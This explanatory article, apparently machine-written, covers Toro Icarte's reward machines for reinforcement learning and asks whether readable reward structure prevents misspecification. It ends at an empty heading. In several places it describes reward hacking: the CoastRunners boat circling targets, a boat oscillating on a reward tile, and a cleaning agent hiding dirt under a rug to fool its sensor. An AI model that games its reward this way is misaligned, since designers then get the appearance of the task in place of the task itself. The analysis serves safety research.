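# Rodrigo Toro Icarte on reward machines as a response to reward misspecification

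## What is a reward machine, and what problem does it address?

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that sets a learning agent's reward at every step. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Rodrigo Toro Icarte developed the idea in his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, supervised by Sheila McIlraith. ANID, Chile's state research agency, lists him as an assistant professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile since 2021.

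Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues published the first paper on reward machines in 2018, under the title *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. The paper starts from the fact that an artificial agent cannot perceive reward in the world, so a person has to program the reward. Usually, the agent can query this program for a number but has no access to the stages and conditions the programmer had in mind. A reward machine gives the agent that access, and its main purpose in 2018 was to let the agent learn faster by using those stages and conditions. It also lets a designer specify tasks in which the order of events matters, which is more directly relevant to the gap between the reward someone wrote and the behaviour they wanted.

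### Agents, rewards and policies

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $p$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$, and the reward function, usually a short program, returns the number $r(s,a,s')$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means searching for a policy with the highest expected discounted return,

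$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\right].$$

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and the same reward twenty steps from now counts for about 0.12. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of rewards therefore prefers the shorter of two routes to the same reward.

The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current step. Many everyday tasks violate this assumption. If someone asks for coffee, for example, a robot should be rewarded for reaching the office only if it picked up coffee on the way. A reward that also depends on earlier steps is called non-Markovian.

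### Misspecification and hacking

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function as written and what its designer wanted. It can be a simple omission. For example, a designer who wants coffee delivered without breakages but rewards only delivery has misspecified the reward, even if the agent never breaks anything.

An agent may exploit such a mismatch by getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, retells the best-known case. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as the reward. Human players understand that the point is to win the race, but the score also rises when a boat knocks over targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could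 turn in a wide circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The score added points for every hit, no matter how often the boat had already knocked down the same three targets. A reward with memory could have counted each target once, or only as part of a lap, but a designer would have had to see the need. In *Reward Machines* (2020), the fuller account published in a journal in 2022, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that designers may neglect to penalise harmful changes and that agents may find unintended ways to maximise reward. They write that reward machines "in general do not address this problem", though the machines may make behaviour that extends over time easier to specify.

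### The formal definition

The 2022 version of the paper defines a *simple reward machine* over a finite set $\mathcal{P}$ of events. An event is a true-or-false fact about a step, such as "coffee picked up". The machine is a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0$ is the one in which the machine starts.
- $F$ is a finite set of terminal states, separate from $U$, in which the task is over. It may be empty, for a task that never ends.
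- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of events that are true at this step, and gives the next machine state.
- $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ is the reward function. It takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

The notation $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ stands for all subsets of $\mathcal{P}$, since any combination of events might be true at once.

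The labelling function $L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$ connects these events to the environment, where the agent observes positions, velocities or pixels. This detector takes one step of experience and returns the set of events that are true of it. The designer has to supply it along with the machine, and the 2022 paper assumes that it is always correct.

A "simple" reward machine outputs a number, while the general kind outputs a reward function $r(s,a,s')$ for each machine state. A designer needs the general kind when the reward depends on details that no event captures. Toro Icarte and colleagues use one for a simulated cheetah-like robot, whose reward includes a small penalty for the force it applies to its joints. Details of the definition vary from paper to paper. In *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, the reward depends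 on the machine states before and after a transition, and the labelling function depends only on the environment state. The components are otherwise the same.

### The coffee machine, step by step

The running example in both papers is an office laid out as a grid. The agent moves in the four cardinal directions. It picks up coffee or mail by reaching the right square, delivers what it carries by reaching the office, and breaks a decoration if it steps on one. The eight events are coffee, mail, office, decoration, and arrival at each of four marked places, A to D. The task is to deliver coffee to the office without breaking a decoration.

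Two ordinary states and one terminal state $t$ are enough. In $u_0$ the agent has no coffee yet; in $u_1$ it has some.

| Machine state | Events at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | neither coffee nor decoration | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | coffee, no decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | decoration | $t$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | neither office nor decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | office, no decoration | $t$ | 1 |
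| $u_1$ | decoration | $t$ | 0 |

The table contains no negative numbers. If the agent breaks a decoration, the episode ends, so the agent loses only its chance of earning the 1 later.

The condition "no decoration" in the fifth row revises the 2018 machine, in which the rewarded transition out of $u_1$ required only that the office event be true. If a decoration had stood on the office square, that machine would have rewarded a delivery that broke it. The two versions behave alike in this grid because each marked square has a single event, but the difference illustrates how small a gap between intention and rule can be.

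In one four-step run, the agent collects coffee and then enters the office. In another run of the same length, it wanders through empty squares and enters the office without coffee.

| Step | Events (with coffee) | State after | Reward | Events (without coffee) | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $u_0$ | 0 | none | $u_0$ | 0 |
| 2 | coffee | $u_1$ | 0 | none | $u_0$ | 0 |
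| 3 | none | $u_1$ | 0 | none | $u_0$ | 0 |
| 4 | office | $t$ | 1 | office | $u_0$ | 0 |

Suppose that on the fourth step of both runs, the agent makes the same move into the office from the same neighbouring square. If the environment state records only the agent's position, then $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are identical in both runs, so no function $r(s,a,s')$ can give one run its reward of 1 and the other its reward of 0.

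The remedy is to let the policy depend on the pair $\langle s, u \rangle$, the environment state together with the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that these pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process. As long as the task is not over, its transition probabilities are

$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

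and its reward is $\delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$. The environment moves as before, while the machine state follows from the events with no chance involved. The step into the office now starts from $\langle s, u_1 \rangle$ in one run and from $\langle s, u_0 \rangle$ in the other, so the two rewards belong to two different situations and the reward is Markovian again. Any policy earns the same expected discounted return in the combined process as in the original task. It follows that any standard learning algorithm will work if it receives the machine state as an extra input, although the gains in learning speed come from algorithms that also exploit the machine's structure.

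A programmer could get the same result here by adding a "carrying coffee" flag to the environment state. The reward machine's state is in effect such a flag, stored in a separate object with explicit rules for when it changes.

### What a reward machine can express

Any Markovian reward function fits into a general reward machine with a single state. More states buy memory of a particular kind. The reward may depend on the past as long as it only has to tell apart histories that match different members of a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. Writing $c$, $o$ and $d$ for coffee, office and decoration, the histories that earn the 1 in the coffee task are those that match

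$$(\neg c \wedge \neg d)^{*}\;(c \wedge \neg d)\;(\neg o \wedge \neg d)^{*}\;(o \wedge \neg d),$$

where the star means "any number of steps like this, including none".

Such patterns cover many tasks. The 2018 paper has a four-state patrol machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent has visited A, B, C and D in that order, then starts again. Another machine, for a task that requires both coffee and mail, branches at the start so that the agent can fetch either one first. The cheetah-like robot earns 1,000 for each lap between two points under a machine that loops and has no terminal state. Conditions and prohibitions, such as the decoration rule, work in the same way.

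This range matters for misspecification mostly because it reduces the need for proxy rewards. A designer who can reward only the current step has to replace "coffee, then office" with a proxy that can be observed in that step, and problems like the one in CoastRunners tend to start with such proxies. With a reward machine, the designer can specify the intended order directly, but still has to think of every condition the task requires.

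A reward machine cannot count without limit, because it has finitely many states and remembers the past only through its current state. A machine with ten states can distinguish at most ten kinds of history, and one with 101 states can count up to 100. No reward machine can reward an agent for doing one thing exactly as many times as it earlier did another if that number has no upper limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues noted in 2018 that going further would require an external memory, and in their 2022 paper they suggested moving up the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of formal languages by the power of the machine needed to recognise them.

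### Adding a stack

Two of his co-authors on both papers, Toryn Klassen and McIlraith, later took the next step up that hierarchy without him. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the machine a stack, a memory that can be read and changed only at the top. At each step, the machine uses its state, the current input and the top symbol on the stack to determine its new state, the reward it outputs and the string of symbols, possibly empty, that replaces the top symbol. These machines can reward any behaviour that a deterministic context-free language describes. Such languages include all the regular languages and some that are not regular.

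The main example is a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and then leave by retracing its path. On the way in, each move pushes a symbol for its direction onto the stack. Once the agent reaches the treasure, the machine compares each move with the top symbol and removes that symbol if the move is its exact opposite. The symbol below it then gives the next move to reverse. A finite-state machine would need a separate state for every path it might have to store. There are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, paths of 20 moves in four directions, and if path length is unlimited, no finite number of states is enough.

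The stack brings that explosion back in the agent's policy, which must now depend on the environment state, the machine state and a stack that can grow without bound. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that use only the top $k$ symbols of the stack. In the maze, the top symbol alone determines the right move, so a policy with $k = 1$ has five possible stack inputs (four directions or an empty stack), while a full-stack policy has exponentially many. In training, an agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 squares, while an agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the 5×5 maze.

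They compared both with a rival extension from *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), by Bester, Rosman and colleagues, which uses counters instead of a stack. With two or more counters, it can compute anything a general-purpose computer can. In the maze, however, the counters had to encode the whole path as one enormous number. One counter-based agent solved only the 5×5 maze and another never learned the task, probably in part because the arithmetic used up the time limit on each episode. On a counting task, where the agent must visit one place as many times as it earlier visited another, the better of two counter-based agents did about as well as the top-symbol agent, but with more variance. Varricchione and colleagues recommend choosing between a stack and counters case by case.

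An agent that sees only the top of the stack can also receive less reward. In a cleaning task with one to five paint stains, the stack held one symbol per stain, and the agent had to request one unit of soap for each. Five agents were given a view of between one and five symbols, and only the one that saw all five learned the optimal policy.

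## What has Toro Icarte claimed for visible reward structure, and what has been tested?

When Toro Icarte and his co-authors write about making a reward function visible, they nearly always mean visible to the learning agent. They have tested at length whether this helps the agent learn. They also expect reward machines, and the formal languages that translate into them, to make rewards easier for people to write, but their reward machine experiments measure how well agents learn.

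### The case for showing the agent its reward

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues accepted the usual assumption that an agent does not know how its environment will respond to its actions. They saw less reason to hide the reward function from the agent, since a person has to program it anyway.

McIlraith's (2021) lecture slides, *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the patrol task. A programmer might write a function with a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one when the agent reaches A, then B, then C. At D, the function returns a reward of 1 and resets the counter. An agent that can only call this function receives 0 at every step until it completes the circuit, whether it has already visited A, B and C or none of them. The four-state reward machine holds the same information as the counter, in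 a form that a learning algorithm can use.

The programmer in this example could read the counter all along, so the reward machine mainly changes what the agent can see. The 2018 paper's only remark about the human side is a brief one, that creating a machine for a new task is "straightforward" once a designer has defined the relevant events. McIlraith's slides go further, describing events as potentially "human-interpretable" and a machine learned from experience as a "more human interpretable concept" of what the agent is trying to do. That wording is McIlraith's, but the talk credits Toro Icarte and others for the joint work.

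### Translating formal languages into reward machines

In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) focus more on the person writing the reward. They say the job is hard partly because the environment state may consist of something like pixels, which gives the programmer no building blocks such as "has wood", and partly because the reward may be non-Markovian. Reward machines help with both problems, but Camacho and colleagues concede that the syntax of reward machines may not suit every kind of behaviour. They propose letting designers write in whichever formal language fits the task and having software translate the result into a reward machine.

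The main example is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about order in time. It adds operators such as $\Diamond$ ("eventually") and $\Box$ ("always") to ordinary logic. In a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, the instruction "collect wood and iron in any order, then use the factory" becomes

$$\Diamond(\textit{wood} \wedge \Diamond\,\textit{factory}) \;\wedge\; \Diamond(\textit{iron} \wedge \Diamond\,\textit{factory}).$$

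"Always avoid zombies" is written $\Box\neg\textit{zombie}$ in LTL. The paper also covers regular expressions, parts of several other languages, and variants of LTL for finite histories and for statements about the past.

The designer writes a list of pairs $(r_k : \varphi_k)$, each of which means "give reward $r_k$ whenever the history so far satisfies formula $\varphi_k$". Software first turns each formula into a finite automaton that is in an accepting state exactly when the history satisfies the formula. It then runs all $n$ automata side by side as one reward machine. If $\sigma$ is the set of events that are true at this step, the machine gives the reward

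$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left[\delta^{(k)}(q^{(k)},\sigma) \in F^{(k)}\right],$$

where $q^{(k)}$ is the current state of automaton $k$, $\delta^{(k)}$ is its transition function and $F^{(k)}$ is its set of accepting states. The bracket counts as 1 if the automaton has just moved into an accepting state (or stayed in one) and as 0 otherwise. Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine gives exactly the rewards that the list specifies.

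The machine can be very large. For the versions of LTL in the paper, an automaton's number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, although, according to the paper, existing tools work well in practice. The combined machine can have as many states as the product of the automata's sizes, so three formulas with five-state automata could produce 125 states. A designer who takes this route will probably check the formulas rather than the machine the agent uses.

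Checking a formula takes care too. For the coffee task, with $c$, $o$ and $d$ standing for coffee, office and decoration, the paper uses

$$\Box\neg d \;\wedge\; \Diamond(c \wedge \Diamond o) \;\wedge\; \Box\big(c \rightarrow \Box(o \leftrightarrow \textit{final})\big),$$

where *final* is true only at the last step of the history so far. "Never break a decoration" and "get coffee, then reach the office" are what anyone would ask for. The last clause is there to stop the agent from being rewarded more than once. Without it, the history would still satisfy the formula at every step after the delivery, as long as the agent broke nothing, so the agent would keep receiving a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no end to the episode, that stream would be worth 10 at the moment of delivery instead of 1. If coffee were one task among several, it would count for ten times as much as the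 designer meant. To avoid this, the designer has to understand how the translation assigns rewards as well as what the task requires.

A tool called FL-AT now does some of this translation. Klassen, one of its developers, describes it as an implementation of the 2019 proposal, and Toro Icarte and colleagues noted in 2022 that it handles a subset of the languages. Toro Icarte presented the proposal in January 2020 at a University of Chile seminar, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Reward Machines* (2020). The seminar's abstract repeats that of the 2019 paper.

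### From easier to more accurate

Toro Icarte wrote his doctoral thesis alone, although it draws on the joint work. According to the abstract, the thesis addresses two problems: sample efficiency, which is how little experience an agent needs to learn a good policy, and partial observability, where the agent cannot observe everything relevant to its decision. In the abstract, he claims theoretical and empirical evidence that reward machines help with both. He ends the thesis by discussing what reward machines could do for other long-standing problems, namely interpretable behaviour, guarantees that an optimal policy is safe, and agents that understand instructions, but he claims no results on these in the abstract.

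The claim that designers make fewer mistakes with reward machines does not appear in that abstract or in the joint papers of 2018, 2019 and 2022. In the 2019 paper, Toro Icarte and his co-authors promise to ease "the burden of complex reward function specification", but this is a claim about effort, and a formula that is easy to write can still be wrong. Toro Icarte and his co-authors come closest in the conclusion of the 2022 paper, where they see "many opportunities" for using formal languages to define correct reward specifications through reward machines. They present this as a direction for research, and they concede in the same paper that reward machines do not in general solve misspecification.

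### Counterfactual experience

The claim that agents learn faster rests mostly on counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), a method from the 2022 paper. After each step, the agent uses the reward machine's rules to work out what the same step would have earned from every other machine state, and learns from all of these results.

Suppose the agent enters the office without coffee. The reward machine is in state $u_0$ ("no coffee yet"), so the agent receives a reward of 0. The agent can read in the machine's rules that the same step from $u_1$ ("has coffee") would have ended the task with a reward of 1.

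Q-learning, the basic learning algorithm here, keeps an estimate $\tilde q(s,u,a)$ of the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in environment state $s$ and machine state $u$. Each experience moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In the table, all estimates start at 0 and each update covers half the distance.

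| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | New estimate for stepping into the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$, the real one | $u_0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $u_1$, the hypothetical one | $t$ (task over) | 1 | 0.5 |

The next time the agent moves onto the square outside the office, still without coffee, its estimate for making that move with coffee rises from 0 to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$, so it can learn the route to the office before it has found the coffee. Given the same steps, an ordinary Q-learning agent would learn only that going to the office is a poor way to get coffee.

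The hypothetical experiences are valid because the machine state does not affect how the environment changes. If carrying coffee made the robot slower, the environment state would also have to record whether it was carrying coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that when the machine state has no such effect, Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

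In 2018, Toro Icarte and his colleagues used the idea behind CRM in an earlier algorithm called QRM, which learns a separate set of estimates for each machine state. When the estimates are stored in a table, QRM and CRM behave identically. With neural networks, CRM needs only one network, which makes it much simpler to program.

The 2022 paper also tests a hierarchical method, which learns one small policy for each move between machine states and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. This method often learns faster at first, but each small policy finishes its own stage as quickly as possible, regardless of how that affects the next. In McIlraith's slides, such an agent heads for the nearest coffee machine and takes 25 steps to complete the delivery, when using another machine would take 13.

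The same paper includes automated reward shaping, which uses the structure of the machine to add extra rewards that guide the agent without changing which policy is best. The shaped reward can be easier for an agent to learn from, but it is clearly harder for a person to interpret. In the coffee task with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent receives 0.1 for each step on which it carries coffee and nothing else happens, 2 for a delivery, and 1 for breaking a decoration while carrying coffee. Breaking a decoration is no better than wandering indefinitely, since 0.1 per step forever is also worth exactly 1, just as both earn nothing in the original machine. But a person who read those numbers might reasonably conclude that the designer wanted some decorations broken.

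### What the 2022 experiments measured

The baseline in these experiments was a standard learning algorithm that received the current machine state as an extra input but could not use the machine's rules. It therefore had the same memory as the other agents, so the comparison is a fair test of whether access to the rules helps.

In the office world, an agent had to learn to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol A to D, each without breaking a decoration. The researchers ran 60 independent trials and measured average reward per step, scaled so that an optimal policy scored 1. CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and was far ahead of the baseline. The hierarchical method learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. In 60 further runs on the hardest single task, delivering both coffee and mail, CRM's lead over the baseline was smaller. One reason is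 that with several tasks, a step taken during one also provides experience for the others.

The Minecraft-like world had ten tasks, ten random maps and six trials per map. Rewards were rarer there, and the gap was much larger. Toro Icarte and his co-authors describe Q-learning alone as "hopeless" in that world. CRM also learned the best policies in a continuous world where the agent had to touch bouncing coloured balls in particular orders. In that test, a neural network replaced the table of estimates.

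The most striking result comes from Half-Cheetah, the simulated robot that earns a reward for each lap it completes in a 1,000-step episode. Averaged over 20 runs, the CRM agent completed 9 laps by the end of training and the hierarchical agent about 6. The CRM agent had learned to brake before each turning point, while the hierarchical agent ran at full speed and overshot. The researchers gave the baseline 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing, and it never found a policy better than random.

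They then designed a second Half-Cheetah task to be hard for CRM, with a single reward at the end of a long run. CRM gains little from imagining other machine states when none of them gives a reward until the robot reaches the far end. The hierarchical agent reached the goal in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs.

Learning from fewer steps does not always take less time, because the agent processes several experiences per step. The paper gives these average running times:

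| Experiment | Baseline | CRM | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office world, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like world, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Coloured balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Half-Cheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

In the Minecraft-like world, CRM took about 38 times as long as the baseline, but the baseline did not learn the tasks. The extra computation is easiest to justify when experience is hard to collect, as with a physical robot. Much of it can also run in parallel.

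This is strong evidence that an agent learns better when it can use the rules of its reward function, at least in simulated tasks with correct event detectors. The researchers assumed each machine described the task correctly, so the results don't show whether a designer would have written the right one.

### Do people read and write such specifications accurately?

Toro Icarte has co-authored one paper in which interpretability is a central claim, though its subject is classification. In *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization* (2020, published at a conference in 2021), Shvo, Li and colleagues trained finite automata to recognise what kind of behaviour a sequence of observations belongs to, preferably before the sequence ends. On several datasets, the automata performed about as well as LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences. According to the abstract, the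 automata are interpretable because they support explanation, counterfactual reasoning and modification by a person. The form of an automaton makes these tasks possible, but the performance comparison does not measure how accurately people do them.

Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues (2016) observed in *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* that people often regard automata as interpretable, although the word has no clear meaning until someone states an objective. For a reward machine, the objective might be to predict the reward for a given run, to explain why an agent received no reward, or to notice that a condition is missing. Only the last would reveal a misspecified reward, and it is probably the hardest.

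The most direct evidence on people comes from *STL* (2023) by Siu, Leahy and Mann, who call the logic "surprisingly tricky" in the full title. They tested signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for statements about measured quantities over time, rather than reward machines. Participants judged whether a system that obeyed a set of formulas would be safe and achieve its goal, which is close to the check a designer needs to make before training an agent. Some participants were experts in formal methods and others had no such training. To the researchers' knowledge, including both groups was new in work of this kind.

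They concluded that the evidence from human testing suggests that temporal logic specifications "are *not* inherently human-interpretable", and that experts overestimate how interpretable they are. They also found that most of the literature claiming otherwise cites no experiments with people. They allow that formal specifications could help people check systems, given more work on how to present them.

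This result applies fairly directly to the 2019 proposal, in which the designer writes temporal logic and software produces the machine. It is weaker evidence about machines that a designer draws by hand. Reward machines may well be easier to read than formulas, because a person can follow a small diagram state by state, while understanding a nested formula means working out how its parts combine. However, people can only trace runs they have already thought of, and a missing condition tends to matter in the runs that nobody considered.

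McIlraith's patrol example contains a small case of this. The slides present the counter program and the four-state machine as the same reward function. But the program checks for A, B, C and D in turn within a single step, so a square marked both A and B would advance the counter by two and the machine by only one state. As with the two versions of the coffee machine, the difference never appears in this grid.

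## Does a readable reward machine prevent reward hacking or unsafe behaviour?

A readable reward machine lets a person find some mistakes before training, but it does not protect against a harm that the designer left out. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that reward machines do not in general address reward misspecification, which includes such omissions.

### Harms that are not among the events

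This limitation follows from the definition of a simple reward machine, in which the reward depends only on the machine state and the current events. If two runs have the same events at every step, both start in $u_0$ and get the same reward and the same next machine state from the first step. The same holds for every later step, so the two runs earn the same rewards, whatever else happened in them.

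If the robot in the office world knocks a laptop off a desk on its way, none of the eight events records it, and the delivery still earns a reward of 1. Discounting can even make knocking the laptop off optimal, if doing so shortens the route. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 10-step route that knocks the laptop off is worth $0.9^9 \approx 0.387$, while a 12-step route around the desk is worth $0.9^{11} \approx 0.314$.

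A general reward machine, which outputs a reward function for each machine state, could penalise the laptop's fall without needing an event for it. But the designer would still have to write the penalty, and the environment state would have to include the laptop's position.

### Mistakes that a reader can find

Some mistakes do show in the machine's diagram. If the designer forgot that coffee must come before the office, the diagram has an arrow with a reward of 1 from $u_0$ straight to the end of the task. If the machine rewards a bad ending, as the 2018 reward machine for the coffee task could have done, the condition on the last arrow lacks "no decoration". If the agent can collect reward repeatedly without finishing, the diagram contains a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero.

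In their tutorial slides *Reward Machines and Norms*, computer scientists Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan (2025) describe such a loop in a boat race. The agent gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and a small negative reward for moving the wrong way round. It learned to move back and forth on one tile. Written as a reward machine, that rule is a single state with a rewarded transition back to itself, which is hard to miss. Their replacement gives a reward of 1 only after the boat has crossed the four arrows in the order right, down, left, up. Crossing any other arrow, including the same one twice, gives a reward of −1.

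They also write the rule in temporal logic, with clauses such as "after crossing the up arrow, do not cross it again before the right arrow". A boat that never moves satisfies these clauses, because each applies only after the boat has crossed an arrow. The machine is the safer guide here to what the designer wanted, because it rewards only a completed lap.

A reward machine is finite, so a program can search it for rewarded loops and list every rewarded ending. A person still has to judge the results, because some rewarded loops are intentional, such as those in the patrol machine and the cheetah's laps.

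### Why shaped rewards mislead a reader

Automated reward shaping produces confusing numbers because it assigns a potential, $\Phi$, to each machine state and adds $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$. For the coffee task with $\gamma = 0.9$, the potentials are $-0.9$ for $u_0$, $-1$ for $u_1$ and 0 for the terminal state. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 for breaking a decoration while carrying coffee, and 0.9 for breaking one before it has coffee.

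The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards cancel. Over an episode of $n$ steps, they add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(u_{k+1}) - \Phi(u_k)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(u_n) - \Phi(u_0).$$

Each potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The terminal potential is 0, so the total is $-\Phi(u_0) = 0.9$ for every run that finishes. If the run never finishes, $\gamma^n$ shrinks towards 0 and the total approaches 0.9.

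| Run | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee at step 2, office at step 4 | 0.729 | 1.629 |
| Decoration broken at step 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Endless wandering without coffee | 0 | 0.9 |

Every policy gains 0.9, so the ranking of policies does not change. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that they cannot give bad endings a different potential, because the guarantee holds only if all terminal states share the same potential. A reviewer should therefore read the original machine and ignore the shaped rewards. The guarantee also does not cover an agent's behaviour while it is still learning. An agent that has just received 0.9 for breaking a decoration and 0.09 for an uneventful step may well favour breaking decorations until its estimates improve.

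### A correct event and a risky policy

Even when the designer includes the right event, the optimal policy can be unsafe. In the coffee machine, breaking a decoration ends the episode with a reward of 0. Suppose that the floor is slippery and the robot has two routes. One takes 20 steps and is completely safe. The other takes 10 steps but passes close to the decorations, with a 50 percent chance that the robot will slide into one. With a discount factor of 0.9, their values are

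$$0.9^{19} \approx 0.135 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.194.$$

The optimal policy takes the risky route, and would do so for any breakage risk below about 65 percent. A reader could see from the machine that breaking a decoration ends the task and still not expect this. The result depends on the discount factor and the layout of the office, neither of which is part of the machine. Without discounting, the safe route would be worth 1 and the risky route 0.5, so the agent would choose the safe one, but it would also have no reason to finish quickly.

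The obvious fix is a negative reward for breakage. The table shows the highest risk of breakage at which the agent would still take the short route, assuming any breakage happens on the fifth step.

| Reward for breaking a decoration | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| −1 | 24% |
| −10 | 3.6% |
| −100 | 0.4% |
| −∞ | none |

Any finite penalty makes a broken decoration equivalent to some amount of lost time. The last row uses the definition in *Lecture 2* of Alechina and Logan's course on the subject. They credit the definition to the 2022 paper, but they allow a reward of minus infinity, while the paper allows only real numbers. Any chance of breakage then makes a route's value minus infinity, so the agent takes the 20-step route.

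This works only if a safe route exists. If every route to the coffee carries some risk, however small, then every attempt is worth minus infinity and the best policy is to stand still for a value of 0. If the robot might slide even while standing still, all policies are worth minus infinity, so a one-in-a-million risk of breakage is valued the same as certain breakage. The penalty also interferes with learning, because a Q-learning estimate that has once moved towards minus infinity can never come back.

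### Logan's case for safety-critical systems

Alechina and Logan nevertheless argue for reward machines in systems where failures are dangerous, because the public and regulators must be convinced that such systems are safe and reliable. Adjusting a reward function until the agent seems to behave correctly does not establish this, since wrong behaviour may appear only when something unexpected happens. They would like a proof that learning leads to correct behaviour under stated assumptions.

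The proposed method starts with a specification written in a version of LTL for finite histories. Software translates it into a reward machine that gives a positive reward for a successful ending and a negative reward, such as minus infinity, for a violation. Alechina and Logan state that any optimal policy for this machine will satisfy the specification if it can be satisfied.

That guarantee is valuable, but it requires an infinite penalty, or a finite one large enough for the particular environment. In the slippery office, a safe route exists, yet the optimal policy violates the specification half the time when the reward for breakage is 0, and a reward of −0.1 would not change that policy. The guarantee also applies only to optimal policies, and the 2022 paper notes that Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find one when a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

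A proof that the agent obeys a specification does not show that the specification is right. Alechina and Logan themselves call it "nearly impossible" to write an error-free reward function for a reasonably complex real task. Their argument is strongest for narrow rules that people already use and understand. One of their examples is a rule that if a simulated train detects a possible conflict ahead, one of the trains should turn onto another track that still leads to its destination. They put this rule in its own reward machine, separate from the reward for reaching the destination, so it can apply to trains with different tasks. A reviewer can check a rule of that size much more easily than a specification of everything a household robot should avoid.

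### Constraints and shields

Safe reinforcement learning offers other ways to handle the slippery floor. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer keeps the reward for the task separate from a cost for harm, and the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{return}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total cost}] \le d.$$

If a broken decoration costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost is the probability of breakage. With $d = 0.01$, the agent must reject the route with a 50 percent risk but may use one with a 0.5 percent risk. The designer states the acceptable risk directly instead of finding a penalty that produces it. The agent can also still work in an office where no route is completely safe.

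A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks those that could break a safety rule. Reward machines have no such mechanism. An agent that learns from rewards alone usually has to break some decorations before it learns to avoid them. A shield can protect them from the first step if it has a model of the environment good enough to predict where the robot might slide. Reward machines are easy to combine with both methods, since the same events can define the task, the cost and the safety rule.

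All three depend on the designer's list of harms, as a small experiment with a cleaning robot illustrates. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a 5×5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. A sensor counted the squares that did not look dirty, and the agent could raise the count by delivering dirt to the bin or by covering it with a rug. Trained on this count, the agent covered two patches and delivered nothing.

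Osei then added a cost for covering dirt and for ending the episode with undelivered dirt. Training applied this cost as a fixed penalty rather than a hard limit, and also used demonstrations of honest cleaning. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming, but the paper reports a remaining cost of 1 because the agent finished with a patch of dirt it had picked up and never delivered, one of the two exploits the cost was meant to prevent. Osei could write the cost only because both exploits were known in advance.

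### Giving weight to other people's interests

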